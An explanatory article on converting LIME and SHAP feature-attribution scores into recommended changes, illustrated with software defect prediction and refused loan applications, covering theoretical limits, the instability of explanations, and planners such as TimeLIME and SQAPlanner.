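# Turning feature-attribution explanations into recommended changes, and testing whether the recommendations work

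## Predictions, explanations and recommendations

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a model by assigning each input a number, its attribution score, for how much that input contributed to the prediction compared with some reference. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both work on a black-box model, meaning one they can query for outputs without using its internal workings.

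People who receive such scores would often rather know what to change so that the next prediction, or the thing predicted, comes out better. Researchers have built procedures that convert scores into recommended changes, but they disagree about how to judge the recommendations. Most of the procedures come from software engineering and aim to reduce bugs, while most of the theory comes from work on how people can get loans.

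### A flagged class and a refused loan

A defect predictor is a model that uses measurements of a piece of code to estimate the probability that the code contains bugs. *Retrospective* (Menzies, 2025) argues that testing budgets are finite and bugs cluster in a few places, so a cheap hint about where to look saves expensive inspection. It cites a 2018 survey of 395 practitioners in 33 countries, over 90% of whom were willing to adopt defect prediction.

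In Java, the usual unit is the class, a block of code that bundles data with the methods (procedures) that act on them. *Defect Reduction Planning (using TimeLIME)* (Peng and Menzies, 2020) lists the twenty metrics that most of this research uses. They include lines of code, several counts of coupling (links to other classes) and several measures of complexity. Software computes all of them. Each is a weak indicator by itself. When Menzies and his co-authors pruned about three dozen metrics on seven datasets in 2007, two or three remained per dataset, and no single metric remained in most of the datasets.

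*Explaining Code Risk in OSS* (Adejumo and Johnson, 2025) gives figures for Exchange.java, the class with the worst bug record in version 1.6 of Apache Camel, an open-source messaging framework.

| Metric | What it counts | Exchange.java | Project average | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | links with other classes | 448 | 11.10 | 19.4 |
| RFC | the class's methods plus the methods they call | 26 | 21.20 | 0.2 |
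| LCOM | pairs of methods that share no variable | 325 | 79.33 | 0.5 |
| WMC | methods, weighted by complexity | 26 | 8.57 | 1.6 |

The data behind such examples are ageing. Menzies, who helped assemble the public collection, complains that researchers still rely on datasets such as the one for the Xalan project, first published in 2010. Peng and Menzies tested their recommendations on Xalan, among other projects.

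In the second case, a lender has turned down a person's loan application. The lender's model uses data such as income, debts and payment history to estimate whether the applicant will repay, but the applicant sees only the refusal.

### How LIME works

LIME approximates a black-box model near one case with a model simple enough to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it mainly for text and images, where the simple model's inputs are the presence or absence of words or image patches. For tables of numbers, the standard software also divides each feature's range into bins, by default four, with boundaries at the quartiles of the training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes this step in detail.

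1. Sample around the case. For each synthetic example, LIME picks one bin at random for every feature and draws a value inside it. Peng and Menzies used the default of 5,000 examples.
2. Query the black-box model for its prediction on each example.
3. Weight each example by closeness. If *k* features have left the bin that the original case occupies, the weight is exp(−*k*/2ν²), where the bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls off.
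4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted predictions. Its inputs are switches: 1 if a feature is still in the original case's bin, 0 if not. The fitted coefficients are the attribution scores.

The output therefore pairs each weight with a range of values. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues give an example in *An Empirical Study of Model-Agnostic Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*. Their model gave NotifyBuilder.java, another Camel file, a 74% probability of being defective. The condition "more than 5 coupled classes" had a score of 0.75 towards "defective", and "more than 24 comment lines" had 0.6. Having at most two major developers had a score of 0.77 in the opposite direction. Each range is the bin that contains the file's current value. It is easy to misread as a target, although nothing in the procedure marks it as one.

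LIME's explanations are also less local than the name suggests. With twenty metrics and four bins each, a random example falls outside the original bin on fifteen metrics on average. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that binning before sampling produces a neighbourhood closer to global than local, so the closeness weights have to compensate. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, the scores depend only on which bins the case falls in. A small change in a metric therefore has no effect on the explanation unless it crosses a bin boundary, and then the explanation can change completely. With fewer samples, the scores also vary by chance. When Jiarpakdee and colleagues reran default LIME on the same file, metrics moved by a median of seven ranks.

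### How SHAP works

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a joint payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the solution that Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953. For feature *i* out of a set *N* of *M* features, the score is

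$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

A coalition *S* is any group of features that excludes *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have this case's values and the rest are unknown. In practice, the software fills in the unknown values from a background dataset, such as a sample of past applicants. The term in brackets is the amount *i* adds to the average output once the features in *S* are known. If features are added in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, so the score is the average amount *i* adds over all possible orders.

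*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the arithmetic with a two-feature model whose disease score is 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The four possible combinations are equally common, so the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above average, and those points must be divided between the symptoms. Learning of the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning of the cough then raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. The shares swap if the order is reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30 points, which was also the most common answer when Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 lay people to divide the points as they saw fit.

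The split depends on who the patient is compared with. If the same patient is compared with someone who has a fever but no cough, whose score is 0, cough receives all 80 points and fever receives none. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the same structure with a product of two variables and conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own reference. This matters for the refused applicant because scores computed against all applicants can rank a different feature first than scores computed against successful applicants.

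Lundberg and Lee proved that, once *v* is defined, Shapley's formula is the only additive rule with three properties: the scores plus the average add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores come from the same kind of linear model but do not in general have these properties, because its closeness weights are a matter of judgement. Exact Shapley scores can take a long time to compute, since twenty metrics form over a million coalitions. General-purpose SHAP software therefore samples the coalitions, but there is a faster exact method for models built from decision trees.

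### The demand for advice

Neither method outputs an instruction, and practitioners noticed this gap early. *Implementing Effective Changes in Software Projects to Optimize Runtimes and Minimize Defects* (2025) describes a 2012 panel on software analytics where people from industry objected that "prediction is all well and good, but what about decision making?" *Learning Actionable Analytics from Multiple Software Projects* (Krishna and Menzies, 2017) reports a similar complaint from a 2015 workshop called "Actionable Analytics", where a business user said of the available tools that "they don't tell us what to do".

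Exchange.java shows why the request is reasonable but hard to meet. Adejumo and Johnson gave its metrics to ChatGPT-5 and asked for suggestions. The reply described the class as a hub that depends on hundreds of others, and recommended adding no new dependencies and hiding the existing ones. This fluent reply probably has the direction of the dependencies wrong. The class's 26 methods form exactly 325 pairs, so no two methods share a variable, and its RFC equals the number of methods, so they call nothing. These values fit a Java interface, a bare list of methods that other classes implement, which can hardly depend on 448 classes. It is far more likely that hundreds of classes depend on Exchange, in which case the recommended changes would leave the coupling count about the same. Adejumo and Johnson present the example as a demonstration of feasibility and plan a study with real contributors.

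Some of the pressure in credit came from law. Lenders in the United States must give reasons to applicants they refuse. The position in Europe was less clear. Jiarpakdee and colleagues read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as requiring an explanation for any algorithmic decision that affects a person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that the regulation contains no legally binding right to explanation. Their legal analysis is more careful, though it dates from before the EU's highest court had ruled on the question. They also propose that, whatever the law requires, an explanation should help the person who receives it to understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result in future.

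### Counterfactual explanations and plans

For these aims, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is an altered version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that would receive the desired prediction. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. Such an explanation requires no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of causes, since it describes only how the model responds to different inputs. One case usually has many counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues warn that the nearest may not be the most helpful, because some variables are easier to change than others.

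A plan is a set of recommended changes, given as target values or ranges for some of the features, and a planner is a procedure that takes one case and returns a plan. In the notation of Krishna and Menzies, a plan Δ for a case *Z* adds or subtracts an amount δ*ⱼ* from each numeric feature *Zⱼ* that it covers, and replaces the value of each non-numeric one. A counterfactual explanation can serve as a plan if someone can carry it out. Plans can also come from attribution scores, a project's history or other sources.

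To carry out a recommendation such as lowering a complexity score, developers have to edit code, and one edit changes several metrics at once. When Peng and Menzies tried out common restructurings, splitting a long method in two lowered average complexity but raised both RFC and WMC.

### Three questions

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating the following questions as one.

- Why did the model give this prediction? Attribution scores address this, relative to a reference.
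- What input would have produced a different prediction? A counterfactual explanation answers this, and one can check the answer by querying the model.
- What would make the outcome better? Here the outcome is the thing the model was built to predict: bugs in the code, or repayment of the loan. The answer depends on causes in the world, and no number of queries to the model will settle it.

Suppose a developer splits a flagged class into two files, each short enough for the model to classify as clean. The prediction has changed, but every bug is still there. In the loan example, the applicant wants approval, which is the model's output, so a changed prediction is valuable in itself. But the lender wants repayment. An applicant who gets approved without becoming more likely to repay benefits at the lender's expense, and may end up worse off too.

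Feature-attribution scores describe how a model's output varies, so they don't by themselves show which changes would reduce risk. Tantithamthavorn, Jiarpakdee and Grundy (2020), in *Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, describe a file with a risk score of 70%, for which LIME's top factors were many declaration lines, many distinct developers and a low share of code ownership. They recommend reducing the first two and raising the third. Those changes might help, but Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure association, which amounts to a causal effect only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy.

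Peng and Menzies assessed their planner, TimeLIME, on three criteria that apply equally well to credit. Actionability is whether the person advised can make the recommended changes. Succinctness is how few changes the plan includes. Effectiveness is whether following the plan brings the desired result, which may be a different prediction or a better outcome.

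## Why a high attribution score is not an instruction

Suppose SHAP gives the number of coupled classes the highest score of any metric for a flagged file. It is natural to conclude that the developers should reduce the coupling. That conclusion rests on a chain of four claims:

1. The feature has a large score.
2. So the model's prediction for this case depends on the feature.
3. So changing the feature will change the prediction.
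4. So there is a known direction in which to change it.

The first claim is just the software's output. The other three can all be false, even if the model predicts well and the software computes the scores exactly. The later discussion of effectiveness covers whether a better prediction also means a better outcome.

### Where the inference works

The chain holds, with small exceptions, for a linear model whose features people can change freely and one at a time. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work out the SHAP scores for the model *f*(*x*) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + β*_d x_d* with independent features. The score of feature *i* is

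$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - E[X_i])$$

which is the coefficient times the distance from the average.

For example, a lender's model subtracts an applicant's debts from half their income, both in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone with a result of at least 5. The average applicant earns 40 and owes 10, for a result of 10. Someone who earns 30 and owes 12 gets 3 and is refused. Their SHAP scores are −5 for income and −2 for debts. Both scores correctly indicate which way to change the feature, because raising income or reducing debts towards the average raises the result at a constant rate, whatever the value of the other feature.

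Even here, income has the larger score, but reducing debt is more effective. Every £1,000 off the debts adds 1 to the result, while every extra £1,000 of income adds only 0.5, so the applicant could get approved by paying off £2,000 or by earning £4,000 more. An applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for it, although earning more would still help. A SHAP score combines how strongly the model responds to a feature with how far the person's value is from the average, and only the response matters for advice. Dividing the score by that distance gives the response in a linear model, but not in other models.

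### Does the prediction depend on the feature?

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives a small decision tree with three features, and a case for which the tree outputs 1/2. If feature 1 keeps its current value, replacing feature 2 or feature 3 with a random value leaves the average output at 1/2. Replacing feature 1 lowers the average output to 1/4. Yet Shapley's formula gives a score of 0 to feature 1, −1/16 to feature 2 and −1/4 to feature 3. Feature 1 scores 0 because its effects cancel over all the orders in which the features can be learned. Learning feature 1 first lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 1/2, but learning it after feature 3 raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2.

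Attribution scores can also mislead because of how the software fills in the features it treats as unknown. Kumar and colleagues distinguish two methods. The *conditional* method uses values typical of similar cases, so it can give a score to a feature that the model never uses. If a lender's model uses income but not postcode, and postcode predicts income, then postcode receives some of the credit, although moving house would not help the application.

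Most SHAP software uses an *interventional* method, which fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Features the model doesn't use then always get a score of zero. But the software has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a class with forty methods and three lines of code. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are more or less arbitrary, yet they still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the synthetic ones, which made the explanations look fair.

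### How much would a change do?

Even when the prediction depends on a feature, the score may be a poor guide to the effect of changing it. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. Each feature's score is then an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. For example, with *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and both features score 0.5, but adding one unit to *x*₁ raises the output to 1.1, while adding one unit to *x*₂ raises it to 11.

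In the disease model that Lundberg and colleagues used to illustrate SHAP, fever gets 30 points for a patient with both fever and cough, but curing the fever alone would lower the disease score from 80 to 0. Dividing the points fairly between the symptoms doesn't show how much the score would fall if one symptom were cured.

### Which direction?

The simplest example of misleading direction, also from Kumar and colleagues, has a single feature. The model is

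$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

and *x* follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (*x* − 1)² is then 2, so the average prediction is 0. With only one feature there is nothing to divide, and the SHAP score is just the prediction minus this average, which is *f*(*x*) itself.

| *x* | Prediction | SHAP score | Change that raises the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | increase *x* |
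| 0 | 1 | 1 | increase *x* |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | decrease *x* |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | decrease *x* |

Someone at *x* = 1 is at the top of the curve, so any change makes things worse. But they see a high positive score and know that their value is above average, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, they might well conclude that a higher value would be better. People at 0 and 2 receive identical scores but need to move in opposite directions, and so do people at −1 and 3. Knowing the average doesn't solve the problem, because 1 and 2 are both above it and call for different advice.

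Kumar and colleagues doubt that this problem can be fixed just by comparing the person with someone who got the desired result instead of with the average. CF-SHAP, covered below among the ways to build plans, takes roughly this approach. Even when the comparison is with a successful applicant, Shapley's formula averages many quantities, and only one of them is the effect of switching one feature to that applicant's value with everything else unchanged.

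### An impossibility theorem for SHAP

It would be easy to dismiss a curve like this as a special case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the difficulty is general for methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the property already mentioned for SHAP, that the scores plus the average prediction add up to this prediction.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a plain sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

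SHAP in its usual form has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from a reference point to the case. LIME has neither in general.

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves by up to some distance δ. To recommend a change, the user needs to know whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. The theorem assumes that some of the reference data, even if only a single training example, lies more than δ from the feature's current value. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that distance with straight-line pieces beyond it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

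Call the user's chance of recognising a rising model the specificity (Spec), and the chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity (Sens), each taken for the worst case among all models of that kind. Then, whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

A coin flip recognises each kind half the time and so reaches this limit. The user can do no better than guess.

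A loan example shows why. Suppose that all the reference applicants earn £20,000 and the person seeking advice earns £50,000. Two models look only at income, and both output 0.4 at £20,000 and 0.6 at £50,000. By completeness, the score for income is 0.2 under both. But the output of one model is still rising at £50,000, while the other peaked at £45,000 and is now falling. The general proof follows the same recipe. Choose any behaviour near the case and any score, then tilt the model outside the neighbourhood until the average over the reference data produces that score. (Many defect predictors combine decision trees, whose outputs move in steps. They do not strictly meet the richness condition, but the construction works with steps too.)

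This worst-case result doesn't show how often SHAP gives the wrong direction for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence on that. The first is a calculation for a very simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* with a random coefficient *a*. At *x* = 1, with suitable reference data, the sign of the SHAP score differs from the sign of the model's slope more than a quarter of the time.

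The second is an experiment on five standard datasets of numerical tables, including one on credit approval, and three standard image datasets. The researchers trained ten neural networks per dataset and picked 20 test cases. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions and checked which direction gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict that direction from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came out close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, LIME and the plain slope of the model sometimes did much better, but not reliably. On images, no method beat guessing.

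The LIME result doesn't apply directly to defect prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues used a version that fits a linear model to points drawn close to the case, without bins. The standard software groups a feature's values into bins, and a score compares the current bin with all the others. If the current bin is in the middle of the range, the score doesn't show whether to raise or lower the value.

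### Querying the model directly

Anyone with access to the model can avoid this problem by entering the changed values and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed how many such queries it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. They assume that the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input. The user tries *n* random values of the feature within distance δ, and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever moves. This never raises a false alarm. If the feature can shift the output by at least ε, the chance of detecting it is

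$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a 92% chance. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

That is practical for a lender or a software team that owns the model, and they can reduce the work further by testing only changes that someone could make. The responsiveness scores described under actionability are based on this idea. A refused applicant usually can't query the model and has to rely on whatever explanation the lender provides.

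### Can any attribution method give reliable advice?

The theorem about completeness and linearity does not rule out that some other attribution method could do better. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, considered all attribution methods, including LIME. They treat the scores for a case as a direction of change, so that a positive score means "increase this feature" and a negative one means "decrease it".

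Their main requirement is *recourse sensitivity*. Suppose that a person with features *x* can move a distance of at most δ, perhaps under further constraints, and will be satisfied with any result that reaches a threshold τ of usefulness to them. Let *T*(*x*) be the set of all points that the person can reach and that are good enough. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, wherever *T*(*x*) is not empty,

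$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

The arrow has to point towards some reachable success. This standard is lenient because the arrow can be any length, any reachable success will do, and any arrow is acceptable if a person has no way to succeed.

The other requirement is continuity, which researchers often call robustness. A small change in a person's features should cause only a small change in the arrow, so that two nearly identical applicants receive similar advice.

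Theorem 3 in the paper states that the two requirements conflict. For any δ greater than zero and any τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can satisfy both. The conditions are mild. The person's satisfaction must depend only on the model's old and new outputs, making no change must sometimes be unsatisfactory when a different output would be satisfactory, and there must be enough room to move.

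The model *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows the idea of the proof. Suppose people can change *x* by at most 2 and want to raise *f* by at least 1.

- Moving left works for everyone at or below 0.75. From 0.75 itself, a move to −1.25 raises *f* from 0.5625 to 1.5625.
- By symmetry, moving right works for everyone at or above −0.75.
- People below −0.75 can succeed only by moving left, so their score must be negative. People above 0.75 can succeed only by moving right, so their score must be positive.
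- A continuous score that is negative at one end and positive at the other has to be zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between can succeed, and a score of zero points nowhere.

For the full theorem, Fokkema and colleagues replace *x*² with a function shaped like a flat-bottomed valley. When there are several features, they place this function along a line.

Van Erven's failed attempts to upload a photo for a Dutch railway card inspired a simplified example, in which a program accepts a portrait if the contrast is high enough. Contrast here means the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. In one rejected picture the difference is zero, so either darkening or lightening the background would fix it. Integrated Gradients and default LIME gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME with hand-drawn regions gave all the pixels the same large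 positive score, and SHAP gave them all the same tiny negative one. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped. On another rejected picture, where the person and the background already differed somewhat in brightness, some of the same methods indicated the right direction of change.

### Ways around the conflict

Recourse sensitivity is easy to achieve on its own, since the arrow from a person's current features to their nearest acceptable counterfactual always has it. But the arrow may not be continuous, because it jumps where two counterfactuals are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up continuity than useful advice, which seems right, since consistent but wrong advice doesn't help a refused applicant. The points where the arrow jumps may be rare, but they also affect everyone near them,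 because people there receive very different advice from others with almost identical features.

One way to keep both properties is to restrict the model so that the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two acceptable points stays inside the set. Everyone then has exactly one nearest acceptable point, which moves smoothly as their features change. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, provided people can change their features freely. So does the curve from Kumar and colleagues. If a score of at least 1 means acceptance, the acceptable values run from 0 to 2. The nearest counterfactual correctly moves a person at −1 up to 0 and a person at 3 down to 2, although their SHAP scores are identical. For *x*², the acceptable values lie on both sides of a gap, so the set is not convex. Fokkema and colleagues consider the restriction too severe for most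 models in practical use, since adding one squared feature to a linear model can make the set non-convex.

Another way is to change the form of the explanation, so that it lists several or all of the directions that work instead of giving one arrow. People at 0 and at 0.1 on the *x*² curve would both learn that either direction works, so the explanation would not jump between them. This seems the most promising option, because it leaves the choice to the person who has to make the change, though Fokkema and colleagues present it only as a preliminary idea. They also suggest explaining the decision through more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the rejected photo, that could mean contrast instead of pixels, but the applicant would then have to work out how to increase it.

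### How much explanations vary in practice

All of these results are for a fixed model. But a software team could have trained many different models on the same project, and its choice of model doesn't change the bugs in a file. In *An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues measured how much the explanations depend on that choice. They used the same data as Jiarpakdee and colleagues, which covers 32 releases of nine Java projects.

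They tested LIME-HPO, a variant of LIME that Jiarpakdee and colleagues had tuned so that repeated runs on the same model agree, and BreakDown, which adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. For each file, they compared the ten highest-ranked metrics under two models. When the models used different algorithms, they kept only files on which both made the same prediction. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (Shin, Aleithan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also compared models trained on different projects, using ordinary LIME.

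| Difference between the two models | Shared metrics out of 10, LIME | Shared metrics out of 10, BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| One trained on data rebalanced between buggy and clean files | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Different learning algorithm | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Trained on different releases of the project | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Trained on different projects | 4.8 | 5.1 |

These numbers are worse than they look, because the models had only 22 to 27 metrics left after redundant ones were removed, so two random lists of ten would share about four. The top of the list was more stable. When Shin and colleagues compared only the five highest-ranked metrics before and after rebalancing, LIME's lists had 52% in common, compared with about 20% expected by chance. They also report that metrics shifted by an average of 5.3 places after rebalancing, but they counted a metric that dropped off the list as a shift of ten, and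 metrics that stayed on it moved by about two places.

Logistic regression and a decision tree both classified the file ActiveMQConnection.java as buggy, but LIME's top-ten lists for the two models shared only two metrics, the number of distinct developers and the maximum complexity. A developer who treated the lists as instructions would get two mostly different plans for the same file.

Two models can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and faithful explanations of each would then differ, so Shin and colleagues' conclusion that the explanation methods are unreliable doesn't quite follow. For someone who wants advice, the effect is much the same, because a faithful explanation may reveal more about the model than about the file. ActiveMQConnection.java was labeled "buggy" because of a wrongly used variable and an incorrect condition, and neither list included anything of the kind.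 Shin and colleagues examined 90 correctly flagged files by hand and found no explanation that matched the cause of the bug. They considered this unsurprising, since summary metrics cannot represent such mistakes.

The advice can also vary while the model stays the same. In *EvaluateXAI*, Awal and Roy (2024) ran LIME and PyExplainer ten times each on one code change. PyExplainer explains why a model rates a code change as risky and marks safe and risky ranges for the change's metrics. LIME produced two different explanations and PyExplainer four. One of PyExplainer's explanations listed having more than 11 lines of code as a reason for the risk, and another listed having fewer. LIME was inconsistent in 78% of all the combinations of models, datasets and measures they tested, and PyExplainer in 86%.

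Awal and Roy then checked PyExplainer's advice by querying the model. The predicted risk was 77%, and PyExplainer recommended adding lines of code. Raising the number of lines from 11 to 21 left the predicted risk at 77%. Cutting it to 1, which should have raised the risk according to PyExplainer, lowered it to 68%.

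## How explanations are converted into plans

A plan must specify which features to change, in which direction and by how much. Attribution scores help choose the features, though not always reliably. The direction and size of each change must come from other sources, such as the project's history, further queries to the model, or real cases that received the desired prediction.

### The plain LIME planner

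The simplest conversion, which Peng and Menzies (2021), in *How to Improve AI Tools (by Adding in SE Knowledge)*, built as a baseline, takes LIME's output at face value. All metrics run from 0 to 1, and LIME returns a weight and a range of values for each. Peng and Menzies set LIME to place the boundaries of the ranges where they best separate buggy classes from clean ones, instead of at the quartiles. The planner then goes through the metrics one at a time:

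1. If the weight is negative, the current range counts towards "clean", so the planner leaves the metric alone.
2. Otherwise, it reflects the range about the midpoint of the scale. A range from *a* to *b* becomes a target from 1 − *b* to 1 − *a*.

Here is the result for five of the twenty metrics of an invented class that a model has flagged as defective.

| Metric | Current value | LIME's range | Weight towards "defective" | Target |
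|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.72 | 0.60–1.00 | +0.21 | 0–0.40 |
| Coupled classes (CBO) | 0.66 | 0.55–1.00 | +0.14 | 0–0.45 |
| Methods plus methods called (RFC) | 0.58 | 0.35–0.65 | +0.11 | 0.35–0.65 |
| Share of data that is private | 0.20 | 0–0.25 | +0.07 | 0.75–1.00 |
| Fields that hold the project's own classes | 0.10 | 0–0.30 | −0.04 | no change |

The targets for size and coupling look reasonable. The target for RFC is useless because reflecting a range centred on 0.5 gives the same range, which the class already meets.

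The reflection determines the direction and size of every change from the range's position on the scale alone. LIME's weight doesn't show which other range would be better, and the planner doesn't check by querying the model at the target values. The planner therefore recommends an increase whenever a range with a positive weight lies in the lower half of the scale.

Reflecting the range can produce badly wrong targets for metrics where a few classes have extreme values. Suppose the top of the scale is 448, the number of classes coupled to Camel's Exchange.java, and LIME gives a positive weight to the range from 20 to 30 for another class. That class is coupled to at least 20 others, but its reflected target is 418 to 428.

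Peng and Menzies noticed that the plans often contained changes that nobody had made in the project before. At first they hoped LIME had found novel and powerful ways to reduce bugs, but their test results were disappointing, and they concluded that a planner should consider what developers have done in the past.

### TimeLIME

TimeLIME adds the project's history. It compares the previous release with the current one and measures how much each metric changed, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

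$$g = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{2} (n_k-1)\,s_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{2} (n_k-1)}}$$

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the metric's averages in the two releases, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are its standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of classes. If average coupling falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.20 in both releases, *g* is 0.3. TimeLIME ranks the twenty metrics by *g* and allows changes only to the top five.

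This is a rough measure of what developers change. It is negative for a metric that rose, so the ranking must ignore the sign to find the metrics that changed most. It also tracks only the average, so if developers shrink half the classes and expand the other half by the same amount, *g* is zero for lines of code even though every class changed. Peng and Menzies also describe this step as selecting the features with the largest variance, which could produce a different top five.

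The original TimeLIME stopped there and reflected the ranges of whichever top-five metrics had positive weights. The later version, which Peng and Menzies present in *Defect Reduction Planning*, adds a search for precedents:

1. Collect the changes that the plain LIME planner would make to the top five metrics.
2. Combine as many of them as possible into candidate plans.
3. Look up how often developers made each combination of changes between the two releases, and return the plan with the most precedents.
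4. If no candidate has any precedent, try plans with one change fewer.

Suppose the top five metrics for the invented class include all those in the table except RFC, and the fifth has a negative weight. Three possible changes remain: less code, less coupling and more private data. No class had all three changes between the releases, so TimeLIME considers pairs. Developers reduced code and coupling in 14 classes, reduced code and made more data private in 3, and reduced coupling and made more data private in none. The plan is therefore to bring lines of code below 0.40 and coupling below 0.45. The plain planner would also have included RFC and private data.

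A precedent is evidence that developers can make a change, but not that the change helps. As published, the search counts every past change, whether or not the class had fewer bugs afterwards. If developers usually let classes grow, a plan to enlarge a class will have many precedents. Peng and Menzies say they aim for achievable plans rather than optimal ones, and that a planner can learn better plans from a better team.

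The history also doesn't correct the directions, which still come from the reflection. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, TimeLIME's most frequent plan was to increase lines of code, average method size and RFC, and to make less of the data private. Xalan had two common plans that contradict each other. One lowers coupling and adds code, while the other raises coupling and removes code. Different classes may well need different changes, but reflection would also produce such pairs of plans for classes on opposite sides of the midpoint, even if the model responded to the metrics in the same way for both.

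TimeLIME nevertheless produced much shorter plans than most competing methods, and its plans did well when compared with what developers later changed (see the sections on succinctness and on judging plans).

### Rules for what to do and what to avoid

Another way to get directions and targets is to replace LIME's weights with rules such as "files with fewer than 100 lines are predicted clean". *LoRMIkA* (2019) introduced a general method for finding such rules in the neighbourhood of one case. Rajapaksha, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2021), in *SQAPlanner*, turned it into a planner for software teams. SQAPlanner works as follows:

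1. Find similar files in the previous release, after putting all metrics on a common scale. The neighbourhood must be large enough to include at least *N* buggy files and *N* clean ones.
2. Create synthetic files from randomly chosen neighbours. One formula, *x* + α(*y* − *x*) with α between 0 and 1, gives a point between two neighbours *x* and *y*. Another, *x* + μ(*y* − *z*) with μ between 0.5 and 1, shifts one neighbour by part of the difference between two others.
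3. Query the black-box model for its prediction on every real and synthetic file.
4. Search for conditions on the metrics that tend to go with a prediction of "defective" or "clean". The software, Magnum Opus, uses a significance test to discard rules that could easily be due to chance.
5. Sort the rules by whether the file already meets the condition and whether the rule's conclusion agrees with the model's prediction for the file. Keep the best rule of each type.

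Blending real files should produce fewer impossible combinations of metric values than drawing each metric separately, as LIME does, because a blend of two ordinary files usually looks like an ordinary file.

Rajapaksha and colleagues illustrate the four types of rules with a file that has 200 lines of code and a prediction of "defective".

| Rule | Does the file meet the condition? | Type of guidance |
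|---|---|---|
| More than 150 lines → defective | yes | current practice that counts towards "defective" |
| Fewer than 500 lines → clean | yes | current practice that counts towards "clean" |
| More than 300 lines → defective | no | change to avoid |
| Fewer than 100 lines → clean | no | change to make |

LIME provides only the kind of information in the top two rows. The other two rows are about values the file doesn't have yet, so they give a direction and a threshold, both taken from the model's predictions for neighbouring files.

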